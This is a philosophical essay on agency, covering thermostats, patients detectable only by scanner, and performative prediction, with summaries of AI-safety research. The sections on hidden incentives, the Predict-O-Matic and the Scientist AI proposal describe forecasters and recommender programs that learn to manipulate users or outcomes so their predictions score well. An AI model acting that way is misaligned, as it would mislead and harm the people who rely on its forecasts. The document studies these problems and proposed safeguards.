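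But a calculator with a dead display also stores intermediate results and reads them back. To count the chess program and exclude the calculator, we would have to add that the program chooses which line of play to examine because of what it expects to find out. That would make it an agent with respect to its own search, though not with respect to the game. The greenhouse program would not qualify even in this limited sense if it simply works through every vent setting in the same order each minute, because it would be choosing a setting without choosing what to consider.

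### Patients who respond only in a scanner

Doctors have had to judge real cases of this kind. *Can she hear me?* (2026) explains that they have traditionally treated movement as the only reliable sign that a patient with a severe brain injury is aware and can follow instructions. If a doctor asks the patient to squeeze a hand and nothing happens, the patient may not have understood, or may have understood but been unable to move.

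Brain recordings can sometimes distinguish patients who are aware but cannot respond from those who are unaware. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes the method. A patient lies in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and is asked to imagine, for example, playing tennis or visiting her home. Researchers then compare the changes in her brain with those in healthy volunteers who follow the same instructions. In 2006, Owen and colleagues reported similar changes in one woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in which people are awake but show no sign of awareness. The first large study suggested that about 10% of patients with this diagnosis could reliably follow the instructions.

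Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults at six centres. Half had injuries caused by physical trauma, and the median time since injury was about eight months. Of the 241 patients who made no observable response to spoken commands, 60 (25%) responded in brain recordings made with functional MRI, EEG (which records electrical activity from the scalp) or both. The researchers studied the patients available to them rather than a random sample, so the rate among all such patients may be different.

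The other 112 patients visibly responded to commands, so their results provide a check on the method. Only 43 of them (38%) also responded in the recordings, so the method missed most of the people who could follow commands by the ordinary test. If a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that a patient can follow commands, and the recordings detect 38% of those who can and never give a false positive, then a negative result lowers that chance only to about 29%.

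More testing may also find more patients. Of the 60 unresponsive patients with positive results, 36 had both kinds of recording, though only about 120 people in the whole study had both. Even if all 120 were unresponsive, about 30% would have had a positive result, compared with about 20% of unresponsive patients with only one kind of recording. This comparison is rough, because the patients who had both may have differed in other ways, and a second test adds another chance of a false positive.

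A brain response to speech does not always mean that a patient is following an instruction. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* warns that some patients' brains process speech without any evidence of conscious processing. The group of 241 did not respond to commands, but it included some people in a minimally conscious state, who may show other behaviour, such as following an object with their eyes.

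The bedside test was wrong about the patients who really followed the instructions. They had to understand the words, keep the task in mind and imagine what the researcher asked for. This is much closer to directing attention than to having a thought occur to them, so it might be action even on Strawson's narrow account. At the very least, no response to commands is poor evidence that a person can no longer do things on purpose.

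The scanner also gives the patient something like an actuator. When she imagines tennis, she changes a recording that other people can read. In an ordinary ward, nothing that anyone observes depends on what she imagines, so her score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero. In the scanner, with the recording as the variable, her score can rise above zero. Her brain needn't have changed between the ward and the scanner, so it would be strange to say that she gained a goal by being moved. The case supports the cautious interpretation of the measure, on which a zero shows only that the observer has found no evidence of a goal.

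Dovetail can say she was an agent all along. Franklin and Graesser would have to say she may become one in the scanner, if the people reading the recording respond in a way she can hear.

### Blocked abilities and missing ones

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) also distinguish agency, the capacity to act, from behaviour, the manifestation of that capacity. The best poker player at the table may lose with bad cards when she would probably have won with others. Similarly, they argue, a brain has no less capacity for agency when its body cannot carry out the actions it intends.

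They do not go as far as Dovetail, because they require an agent to receive information from outside. They also require that the way a system transforms this information can change as a result of its own earlier responses. In their notation, a system receives input I at time t and gives a response R by a rule T, with a small random error ε. The response then helps to set the rule for next time:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

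They present this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency. An isolated maximiser with no input fails it. The greenhouse program can still read its thermometers, but it also fails if it never revises how it uses them. The patients could well meet the condition, since they can hear and biological neural networks are among the examples of such adaptive systems.

However, the line between changing a rule and changing a state is not sharp. Kagan and colleagues' own example is a simulated electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity to suit its recent activity, using fixed equations. Their tests also look for changes in how a system's output relates to its input. If a system has no output, researchers would have to record its internal response, as a brain scanner does. Kagan and colleagues suggest looking for such adaptive processing in minimally responsive patients.

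The argument from capacity is convincing when something blocks an ability that is otherwise complete. If an electrician replaces the greenhouse cable, the vents will move to the settings the program was already choosing. We can say what the program would have done last night with a working cable, and the program itself needs no change. Milligan similarly holds that a paralysed person is still an agent, though an incapacitated one, and that paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that do not lead to action.

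A Weather Watcher, by contrast, has no capacity to act that its body happens to block. Someone would have to design limbs for it, add something to control them, and teach it what each movement does. Until then, there is no answer to which movement its wish for sunshine would have produced, because different designs would produce different movements.

Whether an ability is blocked or missing does not depend simply on whether it has ever been used. A greenhouse program that has never been connected to the vents already has a complete rule for moving them. A person paralysed from birth is harder to classify, since the brain may have much of what it needs to control a body but has never learned what its signals would do. So an ability can be partly blocked and partly missing, and the argument from capacity becomes weaker as more of the ability is missing.

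Three of the arguments above support agency only where a system's ability to act is blocked: Kagan and colleagues' argument about the brain and its body, Milligan's about the paralysed person, and the weaker condition that a system be an agent in *some* environment. All three depend on what the system would do if its circumstances changed and it stayed the same. The argument from attention does not. If turning one's mind from the clouds to the wind is an action, a Weather Watcher can perform it now, even though it has no limbs and no blocked ability to move. It would then be an agent with respect to its own thoughts, though not with respect to the weather.

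## A forecast, which changes the world only through its readers

A Weather Watcher cannot change the weather but could try to predict it. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls a system passive if its output does not influence its environment. One passive task is sequence prediction, in which a program repeatedly guesses the next symbol in a series and then sees the true one. Chess is an active task because each move changes the position the player faces later.

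A passive system has no reason to plan. Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, describes an intermediate case, where a system's action affects how much it loses but not what happens next. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella is roughly in this position. A bad decision gets her wet but doesn't change tomorrow's weather, so she does best by considering only the day ahead. If her choices did change what she faced later, the best choice today might leave her worse off for now. In Hutter's notation, the probability of the next percept xₜ depends only on earlier percepts if the environment is passive, and also on the system's own outputs y₁, …, yₜ if the environment is active.

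### Solomonoff's predictor

The ideal passive system is the Solomonoff inductor, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could be generating the series, and gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. When a new symbol arrives, it drops the programs that predicted something else. Its forecast is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

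Suppose the series so far is 0101, and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program alternates forever, while a 13-bit program alternates for four symbols and then prints only ones. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer, so the inductor gives the next symbol an 8/9 chance of being 0. (In reality, infinitely many programs would fit, and no computer could carry out the whole calculation.) *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* connects this preference for short programs with Occam's razor. It also reports Solomonoff's main result, that the inductor's probabilities converge to the true ones, provided some program could generate the true probabilities.

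Some writers refuse to call the inductor an agent because it learns but does not plan. It has no preference about which symbol comes next, and it does not compare forecasts by their effects. The inductor may still contain agents in a sense. If the series records chess games, the shortest program that reproduces it may well include a chess player.

But the inductor's behaviour would not show that it cannot plan. Hutter also defines an ideal *agent* for environments whose probabilities are known, and shows that on a sequence prediction task it behaves exactly as an ideal predictor would. Someone who had watched the agent and the predictor only on passive tasks could not tell which would start to plan if its outputs began to have effects.

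### Publishing the forecast

Unlike a forecast of the planets' positions, a traffic forecast can affect what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

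Suppose a website announces each morning how congested a road will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Drivers who expect congestion go another way, so actual congestion is 0.9 minus half the announced figure. The site first announces 0.9, and congestion turns out to be 0.45. The next day it announces 0.45, and congestion is 0.675. It then announces 0.675, and congestion is 0.5625. Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the figures settle at 0.6, where the forecast comes true because 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If each rise in the announced figure caused a fall in congestion larger than the rise, the errors would grow instead. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of repeated correction converges under certain conditions, including that outcomes do not respond too strongly to the forecasts.

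They distinguish two things that one might want from a forecasting model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people use the model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the outcomes that the model itself helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

- **Performative optimality.** The model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models.
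- **Performative stability.** No other model would have a lower average loss on the outcomes that this model produces, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged.

According to *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), one can check stability by looking back at the data that actually resulted, but checking optimality also requires asking what data *would have resulted* from using a different model.

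In the traffic example, 0.6 is both stable and optimal because its error is zero. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version of their example, a forecast q for the chance of heads makes the actual chance 0.6 + 0.2q, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

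| Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.83 (optimal) | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast is accurate. The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads, but its average error is lower, because announcing it makes heads more likely and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. So a forecaster who cared only about her average error would announce a figure she knew to be wrong.

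A stable forecast can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which repeated correction settles on the forecast with the highest performative risk. A forecaster who looked only at the data her forecasts had produced would have no sign that another forecast would have done better.

### Having an influence and aiming at one

The website's forecast of 0.6 and the coin forecaster's 0.83 both affect the outcomes they predict. The site reaches 0.6 by repeatedly announcing what it last observed, and it would follow the same procedure if no driver read the forecast. The coin forecaster, however, has a reason to announce 0.83 only because the announcement changes the coin's chance of heads. If the announcement had no effect on the coin, she would do best to announce its actual chance of heads.

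*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise separates the need for accuracy from the desire to steer the environment towards some outcome. A doctor who predicts an illness usually hopes to prevent it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and so looks wrong in hindsight.

A record of accurate forecasts does not show which kind of forecaster made them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make forecasts that no efficient test could distinguish from the true outcomes. Some inaccurate records are just as uninformative. The disease forecast, for example, may have been wrong because people believed it.

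Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about a general-purpose prediction machine that might come to manipulate the world to make its predictions come true. Perhaps it could do so only if it understood that the predictions were its own. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considers a machine without this understanding. Its model of the world might include a thing called the Predict-O-Matic, but the machine would not recognize that thing as itself.

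However, self-knowledge may not be necessary. Suppose a company keeps several prediction programs and regularly discards those with the most errors. A program whose forecasts happen to make the world more predictable will tend to survive, whether or not it has a model of itself. The survivors would then make forecasts that are good at influencing the world, although none of them worked out how to do this.

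### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training can select for influence in this way. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a program's performance, and *hidden* if the program would not learn that behaviour however long it trained. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the measure of performance stays the same.

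In the simplest test, a program forecasts two numbers at each step. Both vary randomly around zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero at the next step. This forecast adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error at the current step and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next. If that variance is more than 0.25, the program can reduce its total error by making one forecast worse.

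Ordinary training adjusts the forecasts to reduce the current error, and programs trained this way almost never exploited the loophole. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of the program learn side by side. The method regularly replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly varies how fast each one learns. A copy that happened to forecast more than 0.5 had an easier second number to predict, so it was more likely to survive. With large populations, the programs often ended up making the bad forecast.

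These programs received no inputs and had no model of the world. Each learned only two numbers, its two forecasts. So something in the selection process must have favoured the bad forecast because of its effects.

The second test replaced forecasts with a choice between cooperating and defecting. The program plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
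|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set each program to count only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training again led many programs to cooperate, even when selection took place after every step and so was not based on rewards over a longer period.

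A standard method called Q-learning sometimes failed the second test even without a population. It estimates the average reward for each move, and in three of five runs the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared the 0 it got for cooperating twice with the −0.5 it got for defecting twice. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting, although defecting would have given a higher immediate reward in every case. So setting a program to ignore the future doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if it had no influence on the future.

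As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another program got the benefit of its investment. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although programs in groups of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when selection took place after every step.

The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation, which modeled a service that recommends news articles. A program predicts which type of article a user will click on and shows it at the top of the page. Seeing an article increases the user's interest in similar ones, and users become more or less loyal depending on how much they like what they see. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type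 of user was left. Programs trained this way caused larger changes than equally accurate ordinary programs when accuracy was above 60%, but smaller changes when accuracy was low.

Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it cannot show how much real services change their users. The experiments do show that two training methods with the same measure of accuracy can differ in whether they favour influencing users.

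Later theorists considered whether a better score would remove the incentive. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting what she believes, provided that her report doesn't influence the outcome. Squared error is one such rule, and it fails in the coin example because the report does influence the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Within his model, which allows for audits of the experts, he constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem.

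Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can make the best report as close as one likes to a forecast that comes true. No such rule exists for three or more outcomes. They also show that rewarding performative stability, instead of a high score, encourages forecasts that match what the forecaster believes after announcing them. The incentive to forecast honestly therefore depends on whether the forecaster gets credit for having made the world easier to predict.

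### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to build a very capable predictor that is not an agent, which they call Scientist AI. They hold that agency comes in degrees and depends on a system's affordances (the range of things it can do), its goal-directedness and its intelligence. Their example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. (In practice, many such patients can communicate by moving their eyes.)

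Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It would only answer questions, so its affordances would be narrow, but it would still have some. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through its human operators.

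To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggest asking what would happen if the Scientist AI did not exist or had no effect. For the road, the answer would be 0.9. This is correct for a road without published forecasts, and would be useful to a planner who kept it to herself. If she published it, congestion would be 0.45, half of what she had announced. Asking the question this way removes any advantage in manipulating drivers, but the answer then doesn't describe the road its readers will drive on.

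A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), handles publication differently. It would let the system predict the effects of its own answers by treating each possible announcement as an intervention. The system could report what congestion would follow from announcing 0.5, 0.6 or any other figure. Separate code, which people can inspect, would then choose what to announce. In the road example, only 0.6 would come true. If several figures would come true, the code would choose between them by explicit rules, and if none would, it could choose one that came close.

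The 2026 paper's central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training. Developers must train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select a version because of what happened when people used its answers. This rules out the selection that made Krueger and colleagues' programs exploit their influence. Developers could not even choose between saved versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release. They would also record most text as "this person claimed x" instead of as x, so that the system learns to explain what people say rather than to continue it. This is meant to stop it from picking up human goals by imitation.

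Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would cause serious harm despite a safety check. They group predictors by how well they meet the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share, then

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

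If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in every group (R), and training could multiply that share by no more than 100 (C), the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The safety case therefore depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which few predictors would make by chance, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those errors. They defend both claims as assumptions and do not claim to have proved them. They also specify what data preparation must achieve, but do not give a finished method for it.

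Selection can take place outside the training process. The 2026 paper allows developers to add the observed consequences of earlier answers to the data for a later training run. That alone resembles the traffic site correcting its figures, and need not favour influence. But if several companies sold predictors and customers kept whichever had the best record, the customers would be selecting among predictors, as population-based training did in the experiments. Even if each company followed the rules for training its own predictor, the ones customers kept could still be those whose answers made the world easier to predict.

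*AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a supporting role in a larger system. If an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the likely consequences before anyone allowed the installation. The paper adds independent verification and operational controls, so safety does not depend on the predictor alone.

### Answers that act through their users

One objection is that a system whose answers people follow is acting on the world, however it was trained. In one version of the bank example, either of two forecasts would be correct if the predictor gave it. If the predictor gives a borrower a 10% chance of default, the bank charges a low rate and the chance is 10%. If it gives a figure of 30%, the bank charges a high rate and the chance is 30%. Both answers are honest, so a requirement to be honest doesn't settle which one to give, yet the choice may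 determine whether the borrower keeps her house.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor only describes what would follow from each figure, and that the surrounding code chooses one by rules that somebody wrote down and can be asked to defend. This answers the charge that the predictor has a hidden aim, but the choice could still do harm, because the rules could favour the bank.

A user can also supply the missing goal. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve some goal, following its answer, reporting the results and asking again. In the 2026 paper, they accordingly exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantees and say that the guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agentic system. Their claim is therefore compatible with the objection, because the predictor could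 have no goals even while someone with a goal acted on all its predictions.

### Whether influence through readers is enough

A printed tide table affects when ships leave harbour. If influence through readers were enough for agency, the table would be an agent, as it is in Barnard and Simon's broad sense. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* requires slightly more, since it gives a score of zero to a system with only one available output. By that standard the tide table is not an agent, but the traffic site is, because it could announce many different figures and each would change the traffic.

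Franklin and Graesser would add feedback, which the site has if it corrects its figures by observing the road. Neither condition requires the site to choose a figure for its effect on drivers. A site that aimed to clear the road would announce 1 every morning, true or not, and bring congestion down to 0.4. The adaptation test can detect this difference. If drivers stopped reading the forecasts, a site that aimed only at accuracy would still respond to changes in the traffic, while one that aimed to clear the road would have nothing to respond to. The accurate site might still count as an agent with respect to its own errors, which it works to reduce, but not with respect to the traffic.

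So influence through readers is enough for agency only under the loosest definitions. Under accounts that require a purpose, it also matters what explains the figure. The explanation may lie outside the program that produces the figure, as in Krueger and colleagues' first test, where it lay in the selection process.

Human forecasters are harder to classify because they choose to publish. Suppose two people each announce a 30% chance of a flood, and the valley's residents leave. The first believes the figure, while the second believes the chance is 10% but wants everyone to leave. Only the second chose the number for its effect, but the first may also have published hers so that people could get out in time. A program that returns a probability on request makes neither choice, and someone else decides to put its answer where the residents will read it.

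## A thermostat program moved to a web page

A website that forecasts traffic needs readers to act on its forecasts, but it can measure the traffic without them. Some programs depend on people for their input as well. Suppose someone copies a thermostat's program onto a web page. A visitor types in the temperature of her room, and the page displays "on" or "off" for the heater. The page does the same computation as a thermostat, yet it seems much less like an agent.

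The example comes from a reader's comment on *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post summarises a report by Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts these services with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period. The commenter pointed out that Google Maps seems like a tool, although it searches for the best route and can plan around any obstacle on its map. A thermostat is much simpler, but it measures the local temperature and controls a heater directly. The commenter concluded that people treat the thermostat as an agent partly because its input and output extend into the real world, and that its program would lose this apparent agency if it were moved to a web page.

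### From the room to the heater and back

Suppose both versions follow the rule "on below 20°C, otherwise off".

| What happens | Thermostat on the wall | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| The room cools to 18°C | The sensor sends the number 18 to the program | The user reads 18 on a thermometer and types it in |
| The program compares 18 with 20 | The result is "on" | The result is "on" |
| The result leaves the program | A switch closes and the heater starts | The page displays "on", and the user reads it and starts the heater |
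| The room reaches 20°C | The sensor sends the number 20 and the heater stops | Nothing changes until the user types in a new reading |

The comparison with 20 is the same in both columns. On the web page, the user enters the reading, sets the heater according to the result, and decides when to do so. If she falls asleep with the heater on, the room keeps getting warmer, whereas the thermostat on the wall checks the temperature all night.

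A conscientious user would make the two versions much more alike. Suppose that in winter the room is warm after an hour with the heater on and cold after an hour with it off. The user types in "warm" or "cold" every hour. If she always follows the page, its output determines its next input, so its empowerment over an hour is one bit, the same as the wall unit's. If she follows it only half the time and otherwise sets the heater by tossing a coin, the heater matches the page's output three times in four, and the page's empowerment falls to about 0.19 bits. A faulty wire that switched the heater at random half the time would reduce the wall unit's empowerment by the same amount.

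The page can also serve many rooms. If a thousand people use it in turn, each reading comes from a different room than the last, so the page's output for one room doesn't affect the next reading. Its empowerment is zero from one reading to the next, but it can be above zero over the thousand readings before the same user comes back. Whether the page has feedback therefore depends partly on whether we follow the page or one of its users.

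### Where the agent might be

The commenter's view is roughly that the thermostat on the wall is an agent and the page is not. This fits Franklin and Graesser's remark that an agent must not need someone else to supply its input and use its output. But machines could gradually take over the user's work. A camera could read the thermometer and enter the number, and an electrician could connect the page's output to the heater. The result would be an ordinary thermostat whose program ran on a distant server. Under a relational definition, the program can become part of an agent in this way without changing. It is harder to say whether there is an agent when the camera enters the temperature but the page's output is not yet connected to the heater.

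In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't build a general agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Shah replied that the result would still differ from a single system trained towards one long-term goal, since its aim would depend on what people asked the planner to do. People could also inspect a plan before anything acted on it. The user of the web page can do this every time. If she sees "on" when she is about to go out for the day, she can leave the heater off. She therefore does more than pass the program's output to the heater, and connecting the page directly to the heater would remove her check.

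The page would seem more like an agent if it took its user into account. Nothing in the program currently represents her. Suppose it recorded how often she followed its advice, calculated that she started the heater too late, and began to display "on" at 21° so that the room would stay near 20°. It would then be choosing its output for the effect on her behaviour and using her as its actuator.

Alternatively, the page and its user may together be an agent. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting. It can be a robot, which couples a computer with physical sensors and actuators, or it can couple an expert system, a computer that gives specialist advice, with a human who "provides perceptual information and carries out the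 task". On this account, the page does the reasoning and the user does the perceiving and acting.

However, Poole and Mackworth's examples of agents range from a simple thermostat to society itself, and include "a diagnostic advising system whose perceptions and actions are mediated by human beings". Here the agent seems to be the advising system alone, with people connecting it to its environment. Whether the agent includes the user matters because Poole and Mackworth say that what an agent does depends partly on its abilities, meaning the basic actions it can carry out. The page and its user together can turn on the heater, while the page alone can only display one of two words.

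One could object that this counts too many combinations as agents, as happened with the rock and the plumber who chose it to block a pipe. The user was an agent before she visited the page, and the page adds little, since anyone who can read a thermometer can compare the reading with 20. The page contributes more when its user could not do the reasoning herself. A health worker with a diagnostic program might treat an illness she would not have recognised, and the program could not have examined the patient, so it makes more sense to credit the treatment to both.

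A combined agent's goal can still be unclear. Poole and Mackworth say that an agent's preferences are often its designer's, and that the agent need not know them explicitly. The designer of the page chose 20°, but the user may want 17° to save money. The pair acts on the designer's preference if she follows the page, and on hers if she overrules it.

One could also argue that agency belongs to a whole system, so neither program is an agent. If someone left the wall thermostat's chip in a drawer, few people would call the chip an agent. On this view, the agent was the chip together with its sensor, switch and heater. Moving the program to a web page replaces some of these parts with a person, but the program by itself was not an agent before the move either.

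This explains why the same computation seems different in the two places, but it leaves open where the whole system ends. The heater depends on a power station, and the page depends on a server and the people who maintain it. A similar list for Google Maps would include everyone who collects its geographical data or adds information about local businesses, and perhaps the drivers who use it. We would learn very little by calling everything on such a list one agent.

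A system also needn't have a consistent goal just because its parts do. Shah notes that a system of rational agents will not necessarily look rational. Suppose three flatmates vote on the setting of a shared heater. Ann prefers 17° to 20°, and 20° to 23°. Ben prefers 20° to 23°, and 23° to 17°. Cal wants 23°, but if he can't have that he would rather save money, so he prefers 17° to 20°. Whatever the setting is, two of the three would vote to change it. At 17° Ben and Cal want 23°, at 23° Ann and Ben want 20°, and at 20° Ann and Cal want 17°. The household therefore isn't trying to reach any particular temperature, even though each flatmate has consistent preferences.

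### Four features that can come apart

Some writers divide agency into four features, which different parties can supply. *Goals* are what an agent acts to achieve. *Situational awareness* is its understanding of its circumstances, including which information matters. *Planning capacity* is the ability to take a description of a situation and a goal and describe an action that would help achieve the goal. *Implementation capacity* is the ability to carry out the action, and can include tools, money and employees. In a person, the four may be thoroughly mixed together. When different parties supply them, something has to pass information between those parties, and AI developers call that connecting system scaffolding.

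Someone who consults a coach has her own goals, describes her situation and carries out the plan the coach gives her. A management consultant may assess the situation as well as provide the plan. A company has no thoughts of its own, but it has the goal of making money for its shareholders, which its board has a duty to pursue. The board decides, for example, whom to appoint as chief executive, and the company formally makes the appointment. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which are the patient's wishes. The executor of a will is in much the same position.

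| Arrangement | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client and coach | client | client | coach | client |
| Company and board | company | board | board | company |
| Patient in a coma and doctor | patient | doctor | doctor | doctor |
| Thermostat on the wall | owner, by setting the dial | thermostat | thermostat | thermostat and heater |
| Web page and user | user | user | page | user |

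The page is in the same position as the coach, except that it also supplies part of the goal, because its designer wrote the number 20 into it. If the user entered the temperature instead, the page would supply only planning. The wall unit's owner also sets its goal, but once she has set the dial, the unit supplies nearly everything else, even when she is out.

Something can produce plans without having goals of its own. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. But an adviser may have a conflict of interest that distorts the advice. If a power company ran the page and raised the program's threshold from 20 to 22, users who trusted it would buy more electricity. The program would still make a single comparison, and a user could discover the company's interest only by trying several readings or being told how the page worked.

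The division describes what the page lacks more exactly than the word "agent" does, but it doesn't decide who the agent is. The table is the same whether we call the user an agent with an adviser or call the user and the page together one agent. It also matters what we count as a single party. For example, a board supplies planning to a company, but its members are people who each have all four features.

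### The thermostat in different frames

Abel and colleagues think agency depends on prior choices, one for each of their four requirements. They call these choices a "reference frame."

They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, the stick may be part of how she observes and acts, or one of the objects around her. Similarly, the thermostat's boundary can contain just the wall unit or the heater as well, and the page's boundary can include or exclude the user.

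Jiang gives an example in which the boundary changes what theorists can prove about a learning program. The program has only one action. In half of all cases the action earns a reward of 1, and in the other half it earns nothing. The program does not distinguish between the two kinds of case and always predicts a reward of 0.5. If we treat them as two different situations in the environment, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 each time, and the average squared error is 0.25. A standard bound then guarantees an average reward of at least

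0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5,

which is useless, because no reward is below zero. Now suppose we move the boundary so that the failure to distinguish the cases belongs to the environment. There is then only one situation, with a random reward that averages 0.5. The prediction is exactly right, and the same bound guarantees 0.5. The program, its data and its rewards have not changed.

Abel and colleagues cite another of Jiang's results to show that an agent's optimal policy depends on the boundary too. On the web page, the best policy can depend only on the numbers the user types if she is part of the environment, but on anything she notices if she is part of the agent. In the second case, she might leave the heater off at 18° on a bright morning because the sun will soon warm the room.

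Whether a system counts as the source of its actions depends on which variables we choose to include in the causal model, as with Kenton and colleagues' test. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall moves, but the movement comes from the ball and its operator. If a model of the wall thermostat includes only the temperature and the heater's switch, the thermostat appears to start the switching. If the model also includes the owner's decision to set the dial to 20°, the switching can look like a consequence of that decision.

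Goals are harder still, because every system with an output behaves *as if* it had some goal. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°, to which we can assign the goal "set the temperature to 20°". We can even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face a similar problem. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every action is then as good as every other. To rule out uninteresting goals, we need something besides the behaviour, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of whether the description is useful.

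Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count as adaptation. The wall thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold, so its output adapts to its input. But it always responds to the same reading in the same way, so one could also call it a fixed rule that never adapts. The same is true of the page. The page and its user together may adapt in the stricter sense if, for example, she learns that the heater takes an hour to warm the room and starts using the page an hour before dinner.

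On this account, we can't say whether the thermostat is an agent without specifying a reference frame, just as we can't say how fast a passenger is moving without one. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a proof, and leave an exact definition of a reference frame for later work. They also say that the choices involved in setting a frame are arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that those choices make a difference.

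### Whether the choice is arbitrary

A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither speed is arbitrary once we say what it is relative to, and we can convert one to the other by adding or subtracting the train's speed. We have no such general rule yet for agency, so knowing that the page is not an agent when the boundary excludes the user is not enough to work out whether it is part of one when the boundary includes her.

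Some facts do not depend on where we draw the boundary. Jiang points out that many learning algorithms behave the same wherever we draw it, and his main result replaces the usual assumptions with ones that do not refer to it. In the example with one action, the new analysis guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under both descriptions. The room's temperature is also the same whether or not we count the user as part of the agent. If a claim about agency depends on the boundary and the temperature does not, the claim is at least partly about our description.

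Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help to select a frame, though they leave the matter open. Using predictive power works quite well for the thermostat. Suppose the owner is at home on half of the evenings in winter. If she has the wall unit, "It keeps the room at 20°" correctly predicts the temperature every evening. If she has the web page instead, and uses it whenever she is at home, the same prediction is right only on the evenings when she is there. A better prediction has to include the user and her habits. So predictive power supports treating the wall unit as an agent by itself, but the page as an agent only together with its user.

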